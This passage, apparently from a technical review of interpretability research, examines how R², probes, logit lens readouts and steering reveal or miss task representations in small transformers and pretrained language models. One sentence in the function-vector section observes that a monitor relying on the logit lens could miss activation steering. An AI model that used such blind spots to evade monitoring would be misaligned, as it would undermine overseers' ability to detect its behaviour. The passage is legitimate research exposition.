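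The average position is 0 both with and without a country. The best linear prediction for countries is therefore a constant, with an R² of 0. Encoding R² is also 0, and methods that rely on class means would find no direction. But the squared position is 1 with a country and 9 without one, so a linear probe on the square has an R² of 1. In the real network, the squared projection onto the food direction detected countries with an AUROC of 0.98.

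Adding squares and products to the probe's inputs would reveal this kind of encoding. A hidden state with 4,096 entries has more than eight million squares and products, so in practice researchers first have to reduce the state to a few principal components. In the puzzle, eight components were enough for an AUROC of 0.97. But the leading components may leave out the property if it lies along a direction with little variance.

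The length of the whole hidden state may matter too, and length is not a linear function of its entries. In *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, Vardhan and Teja (2026) moved hidden states in the middle layers of Pythia-410M by a fixed distance, either by rotating them or by changing their length. Changing the length lowered accuracy on subject–verb agreement from 89.5% to 69.1%, while rotation lowered it only to 87.9%. Rotation harmed the prediction of ordinary text far more than changing the length did. This is weak evidence that length encodes grammar, because rescaling a hidden state also changes the relative size of what later layers add to it. The pattern also differed in models with another type of normalization.

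### Circular variables

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) found that language models place the days of the week at the corners of a heptagon and the months at the corners of a dodecagon. If we number the days from 1 to 7 and space them evenly around a circle, the best linear probe for the day number has an R² of only 0.66, even though the position on the circle identifies the day exactly. This is because a linear probe's output rises along one half of the circle and falls along the other, while the day number rises all the way round and then drops from 7 to 1. If consecutive days were three corners apart instead of one, each day would still have its own corner, but R² would fall to 0.13.

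If each day has its own label of 0 or 1, the seven labels vary in six independent directions, but the circle spans only two, so the pooled R² is 1/3. The probe's highest prediction is still always for the correct day, so its accuracy is 100%.

A better target for day number d is the pair cos(2πd/7) and sin(2πd/7), which a linear probe can predict with an R² of 1. Choosing this target requires knowing the period in advance, but plotting the mean hidden state for each day along the leading principal components can reveal a ring without that knowledge.

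Weekdays also show what happens when one probes the wrong subspace. The 2024 study found that "very early on Monday" lies slightly closer to Sunday than "very late on Monday" does, as if the ring also encoded the time of day. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this in Llama-3.1-8B with sentences that gave a clock time and a day. Within the plane of the ring, the time moved a day's position by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighboring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as much as the time did.

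The model did encode the time, but almost entirely outside this plane, which contained only 0.2% of the variation among the mean hidden states for different hours. A projection R² of 0.002 would be correct for the plane but very misleading about whether the model encodes the time. Likewise, steering the hidden state along the ring hardly changed the hour the model predicted, while steering it along the direction outside the plane changed the prediction by one to two hours.

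### The wrong layer, position or context length

The truth probes show how much the layer matters. Probes for simple facts were nearly perfect from layer 4 onward. The probe for single sums had an AUROC of only about 0.65 at layer 12 but did well at layer 25, presumably because the model has to compute the sum before it can check the answer. Someone who looked only at layer 12 could wrongly conclude that the model doesn't represent whether a sum is correct.

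A very low score on a new kind of prompt can even be a sign that a probe has picked up information. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on simple facts and tested them on negated ones, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". Between layers 4 and 10, the AUROC was close to 0, which means that the probes ranked nearly every false statement above nearly every true one. A probe with no information would have scored about 0.5. These probes may have detected whether the city and country belong together, which gives the wrong answer when the statement contains "not".

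The separator experiments of Yang and colleagues showed that the position probed matters as much as the layer. In their three-layer model, one attention head at each new input attended mainly to the preceding output, which held the task information. Such attention patterns can help identify positions to probe, but patching whole hidden states at each layer and position is a more direct way to search.

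Even if the probe is at the right place, the context may not contain enough evidence to identify the task. In the earlier example with two dice, if the other five faces of each die are equally likely, the probability after a single roll that it is the die that favors six is 3/4 if the roll was a six and 3/8 otherwise. A probe that read this probability perfectly would have an R² of only 0.125 for predicting which die was rolled, and no other probe could do better on average. Longer contexts raise this limit, to about 0.65 after ten rolls. A researcher who can calculate the probability can also use it as the label, and a probe could then reach an R² of 1 if the model tracks the evidence perfectly.

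Longer contexts don't always help. In the bracket sequences of Yan and colleagues, the task is a string of 20 brackets, which appear one at a time at random places among random symbols. Even a model that encodes the whole string has to count the brackets that have appeared so far. Its hidden state should therefore keep changing through the sequence, so a single vector per task can't describe it.

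### Probing for the answer instead of the task

A function vector for capitals should carry the same instruction for every country, "name its capital." A readout that tests for "Paris" therefore tests for the result of the instruction rather than the instruction itself. This difference is central to interpreting *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026), which reports function vectors that work even where a readout finds no answer.

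Nadaf tested 12 tasks on base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B-v0.3. Each task had eight wordings, such as "The capital of {X} is" and "capital({X}) =". Each of Nadaf's function vectors is the mean difference in activations between 15 prompts with examples and the same prompts without them. Adding the vector to prompts without examples, at the best layer and strength, raised base Llama's accuracy on capitals from 8% to 67%. Vectors from one wording worked almost as well on the others (63%). The cosine similarity between two vectors for the same task barely predicted whether one would work in place of the other, adding at most 0.011 to the R² of a regression that already included the task.

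For the readout, Nadaf used the logit lens, which requires no training and applies the model's final scoring step directly to a hidden state from any layer, skipping the layers in between. Nadaf applied it to the prompts without examples or steering, and counted the readout as a success if the right answer was among the top ten tokens for more than 10% of prompts at the best layer. Steering also had to exceed 10% accuracy to count as a success.

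Nadaf expected to find tasks where the lens succeeded and steering failed, but this happened in only 3 of the 72 combinations of task and model. Steering succeeded and the lens failed in 10, both succeeded in 58, and both failed in one. Learning a separate scale and offset for each entry of the hidden state recovered the answer in only 1 of 14 cases. Nadaf doesn't explain why this test lists 14 combinations rather than 10.

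Nadaf then trained a non-linear probe with one hidden layer to predict the answer, along with a control probe that learned randomly reassigned answers. To count as a success, the probe had to reach 10% top-ten accuracy and beat its control by at least five percentage points. It did so in 5 of the 10 cases, shown in bold:

| Task | Model | Accuracy without steering | Accuracy with steering | Logit lens | Non-linear probe | Control |
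|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | Llama base | 8% | 88% | 6% | **40%** | 13% |
| Capital | Mistral instruct | 2% | 54% | 6% | **12%** | 1% |
| Category | Llama base | 4% | 40% | 2% | **44%** | 18% |
| First letter | Llama instruct | 27% | 96% | 5% | **49%** | 31% |
| First letter | Gemma instruct | 41% | 100% | 8% | **91%** | 35% |
| First letter | Llama base | 17% | 46% | 0% | 33% | 31% |
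| Object color | Llama base | 3% | 48% | 2% | 82% | 88% |
| Object color | Gemma instruct | 6% | 90% | 6% | 88% | 93% |
| Object color | Mistral instruct | 2% | 88% | 7% | 88% | 99% |
| Synonym | Mistral instruct | 9% | 44% | 9% | 5% | 4% |

The steering figures appear to be for the best of the eight wordings. For the category task ("dog" → "animal") in base Llama, the average over all eight was 8.5%, below Nadaf's threshold.

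The column for accuracy without steering explains much of the result. At the last layer, the logit lens gives the model's own prediction for the next token. Base Llama names the capital only 8% of the time without steering, so it is unsurprising that the lens seldom finds it. In seven of the ten cases, the model gives the right answer at most 9% of the time without the vector, as one would expect if the vector carries an instruction.

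In the first-letter cases, by contrast, the unsteered models were right more often than the lens. A difference in scoring might explain this. A model's reply counted as correct if the right letter appeared anywhere in its first three tokens, so just repeating the word would apparently pass. The lens was correct only if it gave the letter as the next token.

The five remaining failures are also weak evidence that the answer is absent. Three involve colors, where the task has only about eight possible answers, so a probe can get nearly all of them into its top ten without using the object. The control does this, so the real probe can barely outperform it. In base Gemma, the non-linear probe also failed its test, even though the lens found the right color for 73% of prompts.

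The non-linear probe also missed answers that the lens could decode. On past tenses in base Mistral, the lens decoded the answer for every prompt, while the probe's top-ten accuracy was 0%. This is probably because Nadaf tested the probe on words that were not in its training data. Most verbs have their own past tense, so the probe would have had to predict tokens that were never correct answers during training. Some of the probe's successes are also uncertain. For capitals in base Llama, the test set had about 18 countries, so the gap between 40% and 13% is about five countries.

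Nadaf also applied the lens after steering. In instruction-tuned Mistral, readability for object colors rose from 1% to 92%. In base Llama, the lens found the capital for at most 7.8% of prompts at any later layer, although steering made the model name it up to 88% of the time. This gap is hard to explain if the later layers included the last one, where the lens and the model's output should agree. The model may have named the capital after the first generated token, or the two tests may have used different steering strengths or different tokens for the same name.

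None of these tests measured whether the task itself can be read from the activations. A suitable probe would predict which of the 12 tasks a prompt contains, but Nadaf's wordings would make that too easy because each includes a telltale word such as "capital". In *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Han, Song and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by using tasks with similar inputs. Some tasks were to find the first noun, verb or other part of speech in a sentence, and others were to apply different logical operations to pairs of binary numbers. They could infer the task from intermediate hidden states in Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1 models of several sizes, and the models performed better on tasks that were easier to infer.

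The edit is linear too. Adding αv to a hidden state always raises its dot product with v by α‖v‖², so a linear probe along v can detect steering if the shift is large compared with the natural variation. Nadaf's results do support the narrower conclusion that a function vector need not resemble the answers it produces. When Nadaf put the vectors themselves through the final scoring step, right answers made up at most 3.5% of the top 50 tokens on average in any model, even though some of the vectors gave over 90% accuracy. So a monitor that relies on the logit lens could miss this kind of steering.

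### When a low R² is evidence of absence

How much a low value counts against the task depends on what else the researcher has ruled out:

| Result | Evidence that the task is absent |
|---|---|
| Low encoding R² or projection R² | Almost none |
| Low decoding R² with few prompts, one penalty or a doubtful label | Weak |
| Decoding R² near 0 with many prompts and a well-chosen penalty | Strong, but only against a linear encoding of that label at that layer and position |
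| The same, and a non-linear probe also fails although it can find comparable known signals | Fairly strong for that layer and position |
| The same, and swapping whole hidden states between tasks has no effect on the output | Strong evidence that the model doesn't distinguish the tasks there |

With 40,000 independent prompts and activation vectors of 4,096 entries, the adjusted R² of a least-squares fit varies by only about 0.002 by chance. An adjusted R² near 0 therefore makes it very unlikely that any linear probe could explain more than 1% of the label's variance at that place in the model.

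No formula gives a similar guarantee for a non-linear probe, so this kind of probe needs a positive control. In Nadaf's study, the past tenses happened to serve as one, and the probe failed it. A researcher can also create a control by adding a signal of known size to some of the hidden states and checking whether the probe detects it.

Han, Song and colleagues provide a good example of a negative result with a positive control. They trained a 12-layer transformer on four kinds of regression problem, each of which used a different 4 of 16 input dimensions. Partway through training, the hidden states at layer 5 formed only two clusters, one for the first kind and one for the other three. Replacing the hidden states for one of those three with the mean hidden state for another changed the error little, while making the same replacement across the two clusters raised it sharply. By the end of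 training, all four kinds had separate clusters, and every such replacement raised the error. Since clustering and replacement both distinguished the three kinds by then, their earlier failure to do so was probably not a failure of method.

The model's error matched this account. It resembled that of a regression over all 16 dimensions before the clusters separated, and that of a regression over the correct 4 afterward.

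A model can also perform several tasks well without distinguishing them. In another experiment, the same group trained a transformer on a mixture of linear, sparse linear and two kinds of non-linear regression. It learned every kind except one of the non-linear ones, yet the hidden states for the different kinds overlapped heavily in the middle layers. The researchers suspected that the model used one algorithm for all the kinds it had learned, so they tested this by removing attention heads one at a time. The same heads mattered for each of those kinds, whereas the four kinds in the earlier experiment had relied on different heads. Here, a low R² for the kind of regression would probably mean that the model doesn't encode it, although overlap alone doesn't rule out a low-variance direction that separates the kinds.

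## What has R² shown in small models trained on known tasks?

In a small transformer trained on artificial tasks, researchers can calculate exactly what the model should infer at each step and compare it with the hidden states. Yan and colleagues' experiments on such models make the fullest use of projection R². For tasks seen in training, a few vectors account for most of the hidden state, and the weights on those vectors closely match the correct probabilities. For unfamiliar tasks, projection R² onto the same vectors falls as the training data becomes more varied, and the model relies on a different subspace. The R² results suggested this explanation, but interventions provide most of the evidence for it.

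### Three families of tasks

Each sequence comes from one task, and the model receives only the sequence.

| Family | What defines a task | What the model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Biased dice | Six probabilities, one per face | The next roll |
| Markov chains | A 6 × 6 table of probabilities for the next symbol, given the current one | The next symbol |
| Linear regression | Six weights w | The output y = w · x plus noise, for a new input x |

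The models for dice and Markov chains have six layers, the one for regression has 16, and all have 128-dimensional hidden states. The basic experiments use only three tasks per family, so the task subspace is a plane and the three task vectors are the corners of a triangle in it.

An ideal observer of a Markov chain starts with a probability of 1/3 for each of the three tasks. After every transition, it multiplies each task's probability by the transition's probability under that task, then rescales the results to add up to one, which gives the Bayesian posterior. Suppose a transition from A to B has probability 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 under the tasks. After one such transition, the posterior is 0.625, 0.25 and 0.125. If the next transition has probability 0.4, 0.1 and 0.4, the posterior becomes about 0.77, 0.08 and 0.15.

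### Is the hidden state a sum?

Yan and colleagues tested whether the hidden state is close to the sum of the mean, a task vector and a token vector by grouping the hidden states at the last position by task and current token. For dice and Markov chains, at most 7% of the variance in any layer remained within the groups, so the task and token together account for nearly all of the variance.

They then measured how far the group means depart from a sum of separate task and token effects. For dice, the interaction between task and token never accounted for more than 1.3% of the variance between groups. For Markov chains, its share was below 2% in the first three layers but rose to 13%, 42% and 51% in the last three. In the regression model, it reached 12% near the end.

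This difference between the families makes sense because the next roll of a die doesn't depend on the current one, while the prediction in a Markov chain depends on the combination of task and symbol, and in the regression tasks it is a product of weights and inputs. A hidden state that contains these combined predictions can't be a plain sum of a task part and a token part. Yan and colleagues argue that the late layers show no genuine interaction between task and token, because adding the model's output scores to the regression accounts for the apparent interaction. But the scores themselves depend on the combination, so the disagreement seems to be mostly about terminology.

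### Weights that follow the posterior

Early in a sequence, when the task is still uncertain, the hidden state should contain a weighted average of the task vectors. In the example above, after two transitions it should be

hidden state ≈ mean + 0.77 θ₁ + 0.08 θ₂ + 0.15 θ₃ + vector for the current token

To find the actual weights, Yan and colleagues subtract the mean, project the hidden state onto the plane, and write the result as a weighted average of the triangle's corners. Each point in the plane has exactly one set of weights that add up to one. Finally, they remove any negative weights. The procedure does not use the posterior.

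In the fourth layer of the Markov model, the task with the largest weight also had the largest posterior probability at essentially every held-out position. The Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap, averaged 0.11 between the weights and the posterior, compared with 0.61 when random vectors replaced the task vectors. The weights also followed the posterior in the dice and regression models, and still did without the step that removes negative weights.

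The R² of 0.98 reported earlier for task probabilities is weaker evidence for the individual vectors than it looks, because it comes from a regression that predicts the posterior from the weights. Swapping two task vectors would have left R² about the same, since the regression would have learned to swap them back. The swap would have sharply increased the Hellinger distance, which compares each weight directly with the probability of the same task.

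To test whether the weights affect the output, Yan and colleagues replaced the part of the hidden state that lies in the plane with a random mixture of task vectors, then compared the model's output with the correct prediction for that mixture. For dice, the error fell from 0.11 to 0.03, similar to the improvement already reported for Markov chains. Steering the Markov model to only the most likely task in the mixture gave an error of 0.09, compared with 0.06 for the mixture itself, so the later layers respond to the mixture and not only to its most likely task.

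### The right plane with the wrong labels

Projection R² can't show which vector in the plane belongs to which task. To measure how much this matters, Yan and colleagues repeated the steering experiment with other sets of vectors from exactly the same plane:

| Vectors used for steering | Error |
|---|---|
| The task vectors | 0.062 |
| Task vectors rotated by 30° within the plane | 0.075 |
| Task vectors rotated by 60° | 0.112 |
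| Two tasks swapped | 0.143 |
| All three tasks relabeled | 0.198 |
| Random rotations within the plane (average of 12) | 0.143 |
| No steering | 0.233 |

For any given hidden state, every set of vectors in the table gives the same projection R², but the steering error varies by a factor of three across the sets. Someone who found the plane without task labels would know where the task information is, but could not yet use it to choose a task.

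Steering with the wrong labels still gives a lower error than no steering. This is probably because the target is a random mixture of tasks, while the unsteered model puts nearly all its weight on the task in its context. A mislabeled mixture also spreads its weight over several tasks.

### How the decomposition changes with depth

In the Markov model of Yan and colleagues, the task label's partial R² rises and then falls with depth, as reported earlier. The matching values for the current token and the model's output scores show that the scores take over in the last layer:

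| Layer | Task label | Current token | Output scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| First and second | 0.03–0.05 | 0.89–0.94 | 0.04–0.05 |
| Third | about 0.70 | 0.89–0.94 | 0.36 |
| Sixth | 0.42 | 0.73 | 0.86 |

The fourth layer's value for the task label is also about 0.70. The later drop to 0.42 doesn't mean the last layer has lost the task, because the output scores contain some of the same information. The scores also have an advantage in the last layer because the model computes them from that layer's hidden state in a single nearly linear step. The weights on the task vectors follow the posterior even more closely in the last layer than in the middle, although the sum of vectors fits the last layer's hidden state much worse, with an R² of 0.52.

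A middle layer is better than a late one for extracting task vectors and for steering, because in the middle layer the task adds a separate vector that is nearly the same for every token. A late layer may be just as good for reading out the task.

Which layers have the highest held-out projection R² can also depend on the task. For chains where the next symbol depends on the last three, the highest R² was one layer deeper, presumably because collecting the evidence takes an extra step.

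### Unfamiliar tasks and the variety of training data

A model can deal with a new sequence in two ways. It can compare the sequence with tasks it has memorized, or it can estimate the probabilities from the sequence alone. For a Markov chain with six symbols, the best estimate of the second kind is

P(next is B | current is A) = (times B has followed A + 1) / (times any symbol has followed A + 6)

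If A has occurred ten times so far and B followed it four of those times, the estimate is 5/16, or about 0.31. This method works for any chain, but it needs a longer sequence than recognizing a memorized chain does.

To find out when each strategy appears, Yan and colleagues drew 90% of the training sequences from three familiar tasks and split the other 10% equally among rare tasks, varying the number of rare tasks from 0 to 1,024. They then tested the models on tasks that were not used in training. The models' predictions were closer to those of the memorizing strategy when there were few rare tasks, and closer to those of the counting strategy when there were many. For Markov chains, the switch happened at about 150 rare tasks, when each had supplied roughly 2,600 training sequences.

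The number of rare tasks may not directly cause the switch away from memorizing, because each rare task also gets less training data as the number grows. When the researchers kept the data per rare task constant, the model continued to memorize with up to 256 rare tasks. A wider model also memorized more tasks. The switch came at about 30 rare tasks with 32-entry hidden states and at about 390 with 512-entry hidden states.

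The R² from projecting unfamiliar tasks onto the plane of the three familiar ones changes in the same way. Early in training, R² is high for every model. It stays high when there are few rare tasks, so the model represents a new task largely as a mixture of familiar ones. When there are many rare tasks, R² falls close to zero as training continues.

Yan and colleagues compute R² after averaging over 64 sequences, which usually raises it, so a low value is good evidence that the typical hidden state for an unfamiliar task lies mostly outside the plane. But a low value doesn't show that the part outside the plane contains information about which task it is. Because they subtract the mean of the familiar tasks, R² would also fall if every unfamiliar sequence moved the hidden state by the same amount in the same new direction.

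Yan and colleagues also prove that a model can't predict well on every new task while its hidden states stay close to the plane, if the predictions vary in many more independent directions than the plane has. Intuitively, a die has five free probabilities and a point in a plane has only two coordinates, so very different dice would have to share nearly the same point. The theorem doesn't imply that the hidden states must leave the plane at a right angle. Five is also not much more than two, and at that ratio the simplified form of the bound guarantees no distance from the plane, so the measurements matter more than the theorem here.

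### Is the low overlap more than chance?

Two unrelated planes in 128 dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway, so Yan and colleagues compared the directions that matter for unfamiliar Markov chains with 2,000 random subspaces. They found one plane by searching the whole space for the directions whose removal most increases the loss on these chains. They found another subspace, with seven to ten dimensions, by predicting the hidden states from the transition counts in the context.

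The table gives each subspace's overlap with the plane of familiar tasks in the model with 1,024 rare tasks. An overlap of 0 means the two subspaces are perpendicular, and 1 means one contains the other.

| Layer | Plane that affects the loss | Subspace predicted from transition counts |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.145 | 0.912 |
| Second | 0.079 | 0.849 |
| Third | 0.004 | 0.995 |
| Fourth | 0.014 | 0.837 |
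| Fifth | 0.015 | 0.037 |
| Sixth | 0.025 | 0.083 |
| Average for random subspaces | 0.016 | 0.05–0.08 |

After training, from the third layer on, the plane that affects the loss overlaps the familiar plane no more than a random plane would. In a middle layer, the overlap was five to nine times the chance level during the first 3,000 steps and fell to chance as the model learned to handle unfamiliar chains. Training therefore removed the early overlap, but it left the planes no closer to perpendicular than random planes would be.

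The other column shows that the familiar plane can hold information even when the projection R² is low. In the third layer, transition counts from unfamiliar chains predict movement along almost the whole familiar plane. They explain about half of the variance of the hidden state's coordinates there (R² = 0.49), compared with 5% along random directions outside it. Yan and colleagues suggest that the model still encodes which familiar chains the new one resembles. This information is readable, but the search for directions that affect the loss didn't find it.

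### Removing each subspace

If familiar and unfamiliar tasks depend on different subspaces, removing one subspace should harm only one kind of task. Yan and colleagues removed the plane of familiar tasks and, separately, a perpendicular subspace they had found by searching for the directions that matter most for the rare training tasks. The second subspace has six dimensions for dice and Markov chains and two for regression.

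They report the damage as a share of the in-context gain, which is how much the context normally lowers the loss:

damage = (loss after the edit − loss before it) / in-context gain

| Family | Plane removed: familiar | Plane removed: unfamiliar | Second subspace removed: familiar | Second subspace removed: unfamiliar | Random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 211% | 12% | 4% | 96% | 3% |
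| Markov chains | 132% | 13% | 2% | 99.6% | 3% |
| Regression | 84% | −1% | 3% | 85% | 2% |

At 100% damage, the model does as badly as it would without any context. Suppose context lowers the loss from 1.70 to 1.30, a gain of 0.40. Damage of 132% would then raise the loss by 0.53, to 1.83, which is worse than with no context. The −1% for regression means the loss fell slightly.

Values above 100% are possible because of the over-subtraction described earlier. For Markov chains, γ = 2.5, so the edit turns a component of θ₁ into −1.5 θ₁. This equals 1.5 (θ₂ + θ₃) because the three task vectors sum to zero. The hidden state now points away from the correct task and toward the two wrong ones, and the model makes confident errors. Subtracting the component once would have left the three tasks about equally likely (ignoring the mean, part of which the edit also removes). The large values therefore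 overstate how much worse the model would perform if it only lacked the information in the plane.

The 96% and 99.6% figures are less surprising than they look, because the researchers searched for the directions whose removal does the most damage, though they measured that damage on new sequences. The small effect on familiar tasks is more informative, because the search used no data from those tasks. However, the search excluded the familiar plane and most of the directions that encode the current token, which made harm to familiar tasks less likely. The unrestricted search described above is therefore better evidence that the two kinds of task use different directions.

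The exact percentages are also uncertain. For Markov chains, the damage to unfamiliar tasks in the three middle layers is 0–1% in the layer-by-layer results but 13% in the summary, so the 13% may be an average over all six layers. When the researchers fixed the layers in advance and repeated the experiment with new random seeds, removing the plane caused 177% damage for familiar dice and 130% for familiar Markov chains, and familiar and unfamiliar tasks separated in every run. The separation disappears in the last layer, where removing the second subspace harms both.

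### What the second subspace contains

Yan and colleagues tried to predict the hidden state's coordinates in the second subspace from simple statistics of the context. For dice, they used the frequencies of the faces so far, which are the summary the counting strategy requires. These frequencies predicted the coordinates with an R² of about 0.35 in the first layer and 0.88 in the last.

For Markov chains, three statistics were tested together: the current token, the position and the frequencies of the symbols that have followed the current one. Their R² was only 0.01–0.04 in the first three layers, rising to about 0.8 in the last two. Yet removing the subspace in the second layer did 115–123% damage, while removing only the part that these statistics explain did about 10%. The low R² here means that the researchers had not tested the right property. One candidate is the previous symbol, which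 was not among the statistics. A model has to attach it to each position before it can count transitions.

The regression model has a similar trap. An estimate ŵ of the weights is the obvious thing for it to compute, and researchers have looked for such estimates since the early work on in-context regression. Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2023), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, reported that the late layers of their transformers encode the weight vector non-linearly. Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, studied the simplest case, y = wx. They asked whether a probe can predict w from the hidden states, whether w explains most of the hidden states' variance, and whether changing the encoded w changes the output as expected.

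In Yan and colleagues' second subspace, the weights ŵ have an R² near zero in every layer, while the predicted output x · ŵ reaches 0.83. The low R² for ŵ follows from the high R² for x · ŵ. The inputs x are random and average to zero, so a coordinate that exactly equals x · ŵ is uncorrelated with ŵ. The model could still encode ŵ elsewhere, since this subspace has only two dimensions, which the search chose for their effect on predictions.

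The variety of tasks may also help explain why Yang and colleagues found only noisy task vectors for linear regression. They drew new weights for each of 76.8 million training prompts, so their models had no fixed set of tasks to memorize. Yan and colleagues' regression task vectors, by contrast, belong to three sets of weights that came up repeatedly. Yang and colleagues also suggest that their deeper models had weaker task vectors because these models may be able to approximate the least-squares solution directly in one pass.

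### Where the sum of vectors fails

The sum works for dice and Markov chains because, once the task is known, only the current token matters for the next prediction. Yan and colleagues extended this to chains in which the next symbol depends on several previous ones. With eight possible symbols and dependence on the last three, grouping hidden states by the task and the current token left 79% of the variance unexplained. Grouping them by the task and the last three symbols left only 6%. The hidden states were as orderly as before, but the regression had left out the earlier symbols.

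Some of the improvement with longer runs could be due to chance. Each task has 32,768 possible runs of five symbols. Unless the researchers had several times as many sequences, most runs would occur once or not at all, and a group with one member has no variance left to explain. The 2% unexplained variance for runs of five is therefore less convincing than the 6% for runs of three.

In the bracket task described earlier, which has 16,796 possible strings of 20 brackets, no fixed number of recent tokens is enough. Grouping by the task and the last three brackets left the unexplained variance near zero at some positions in the string but close to 100% at others, where a bracket has to match one much further back.

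The full series of brackets so far explained about 97% of the variance, while the running count of unclosed brackets, which the depth probes on bracket sequences were based on, explained only 16–42%, depending on the layer. A classifier using a two-dimensional projection of the last layer also told apart all 35 possible series of seven brackets with 98.6% accuracy. Remembering the whole series is useful if the model trained on only some of the possible strings, because it shows which of those strings are still possible.

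A researcher could still average the hidden states for each bracket string and call the result a task vector, but it would not describe any actual hidden state well. Checking how much variance remains within each task, as Yan and colleagues do, would show this problem before any steering experiment.

### How the model computes the two strategies

R² helps locate the two kinds of task information but shows little about how the model computes them. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, traced the computation in two-layer transformers trained on ten-symbol Markov chains. They varied the number of chains but kept all chains equally common.

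Models that memorize the chains build and use a task vector in three steps. The first layer turns each symbol and the one before it into a single vector. The second attention layer averages these pair vectors over the whole sequence. The last MLP uses the average and the current symbol to make the prediction. The first layer must combine the two symbols non-linearly. If each pair vector were just the sum of a vector for each symbol, the average would show how often each symbol occurs but not which symbols follow which.

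To test this account, Gibson and colleagues took the average from a sequence of one chain and inserted it into a sequence of another. The model's predictions then followed the first chain's probabilities for the second sequence's current symbol. This agrees well with the work of Yan and colleagues, who used a different method and also found separate task and token vectors.

Models that generalize use an induction head instead. The first attention layer copies the previous symbol to each position. The second attends to the positions right after earlier occurrences of the current symbol and averages the symbols there, which gives the transition frequencies directly.

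Gibson and colleagues also asked whether the task vector in memorizing models encodes the posterior over chains or the transition frequencies. Decoding scores alone cannot easily settle this, because much of either quantity can be decoded from a vector that encodes the other. They therefore trained one set of reference vectors to identify the chain and another to encode the frequencies, then measured how well each quantity could be decoded from the vectors trained for the other. When the number of chains was small enough for the model's width, the chain was easier to decode from the model's task vectors than from the frequency vectors. The frequencies were never easier to decode from the task vectors than from the chain vectors. The task vectors thus seem to represent the posterior, as the weights in Yan and colleagues' work do.

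The two studies explain the switch between strategies somewhat differently. Gibson and colleagues found that models trained on fewer than about 94 chains went straight to memorizing, and they attribute this to a race between the two mechanisms during training. The threshold roughly doubled when they slowed the learning of the induction head's first step to a tenth of its normal speed, and rose about tenfold when they sped up memorizing by giving the model the chain's true identity. Models above the threshold generalized first and could still memorize later, up to an estimated limit of about 7,000 chains. Yan and colleagues emphasize the amount of data per task, which would also affect how fast a model memorizes. Longer training also moved the switch toward a larger number of tasks in their experiments.

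Finding a pooled task vector doesn't by itself show that a model is memorizing. When Gibson and colleagues forced the second attention layer to average evenly over the sequence, no induction head could form. But models with hidden states of about 100 entries, one for each possible pair of symbols, could still learn to generalize if they trained on enough chains. In such a model, the task vector would have to carry the transition frequencies themselves, and the model would rely on the same averaged vector for new tasks as for familiar ones.

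## What has R² shown in pretrained language models?

Researchers can calculate the correct probability of each task at every step for a transformer trained on a few Markov chains, but not for a language model trained on general text, because the text has no task labels and many rules can explain the same few examples. They can only look for similar patterns in language models, and they largely find them. Across 12 pretrained models, projection R² for simple word tasks peaks at 0.51–0.70, usually near the middle layers, and the weights on the task vectors identify the task. It is less clear how much of this reflects the task's rule rather than the words that come with it.

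Natural prompts also differ in wording and length. The word-count baselines showed that vocabulary alone can identify a task, so task vectors may partly reflect vocabulary.

### Twelve word tasks in twelve models

Yan and colleagues took 12 word tasks from Todd and colleagues, such as antonyms, past tenses and English to French. They built the task vectors as they had for Qwen2.5-7B, from prompts with 20 examples in the form "hot: cold". They computed R² at every layer on 60 new prompts per task.

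They also paired each task with an altered version that is rare in ordinary text. Four of the altered versions transform the input word, for example by doubling it ("run: runrun"). The other eight spell the usual answer backward or in leetspeak, which swaps letters for similar-looking digits. As a further control, they used ordinary sentences ending in a colon. The table gives R² at the layer where the original tasks score highest, and the models' median accuracy on those tasks.

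| Model | Best layer | Original tasks | Altered tasks | Ordinary prose | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 13 of 24 | 0.67 | −0.05 | −0.12 | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 19 of 28 | 0.63 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20 of 28 | 0.59 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 62% |
| Qwen3-8B | 22 of 36 | 0.57 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 74% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 18 of 34 | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 80% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 18 of 32 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 66% |
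| OLMo-3-7B | 16 of 32 | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 28% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 19 of 36 | 0.63 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 14% |
| Phi-4-mini | 15 of 32 | 0.57 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 53% |
| Ministral-8B | 15 of 36 | 0.51 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 73% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13 of 32 | 0.55 | 0.04 | −0.07 | 17% |
| Llama-3-8B | 13 of 32 | 0.55 | 0.04 | −0.04 | 8% |

R² for the original tasks rises through the early layers, peaks 41–71% of the way through the model, then declines toward the output. R² followed a similar pattern in the small models.

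Across the 12 models, the peak R² is almost unrelated to how well a model performs the tasks, with a correlation of about 0.04. In the Qwen2.5 family, R² falls as the models get larger, while accuracy doubles. The very low accuracy of the two Llama models may be partly due to the scoring. The prompts seem to end with a space after the colon, and many tokenizers normally join that space to the next word, so the expected first token may be unusual.

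The weights are better than R² at showing which task a prompt contains. Yan and colleagues fitted weights on five task vectors and picked the task with the largest weight. After 20 examples, this choice was correct for every prompt in all 12 models, and the correct task's weight averaged 0.94–0.96. The weights can therefore identify the task every time even when R² is only 0.51.

The method was right at least 97% of the time after four examples but only 18–32% after one, close to the 20% expected from guessing. The one-example result may understate what the models had inferred, because the task vectors come from prompts with 20 examples, and a much shorter prompt could shift the hidden states for all tasks in the same way. If that shift always favored the same task vector, accuracy would be 20% whatever the model had inferred.

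### The exception, Gemma-3-4B

Gemma-3-4B has the highest R² in the table, but it also reaches 0.38 on ordinary prose, which contains no task. Yan and colleagues note that the model's hidden states share a large common direction regardless of the input, and that it is the only model in the set that also handles images, but they do not offer an explanation.

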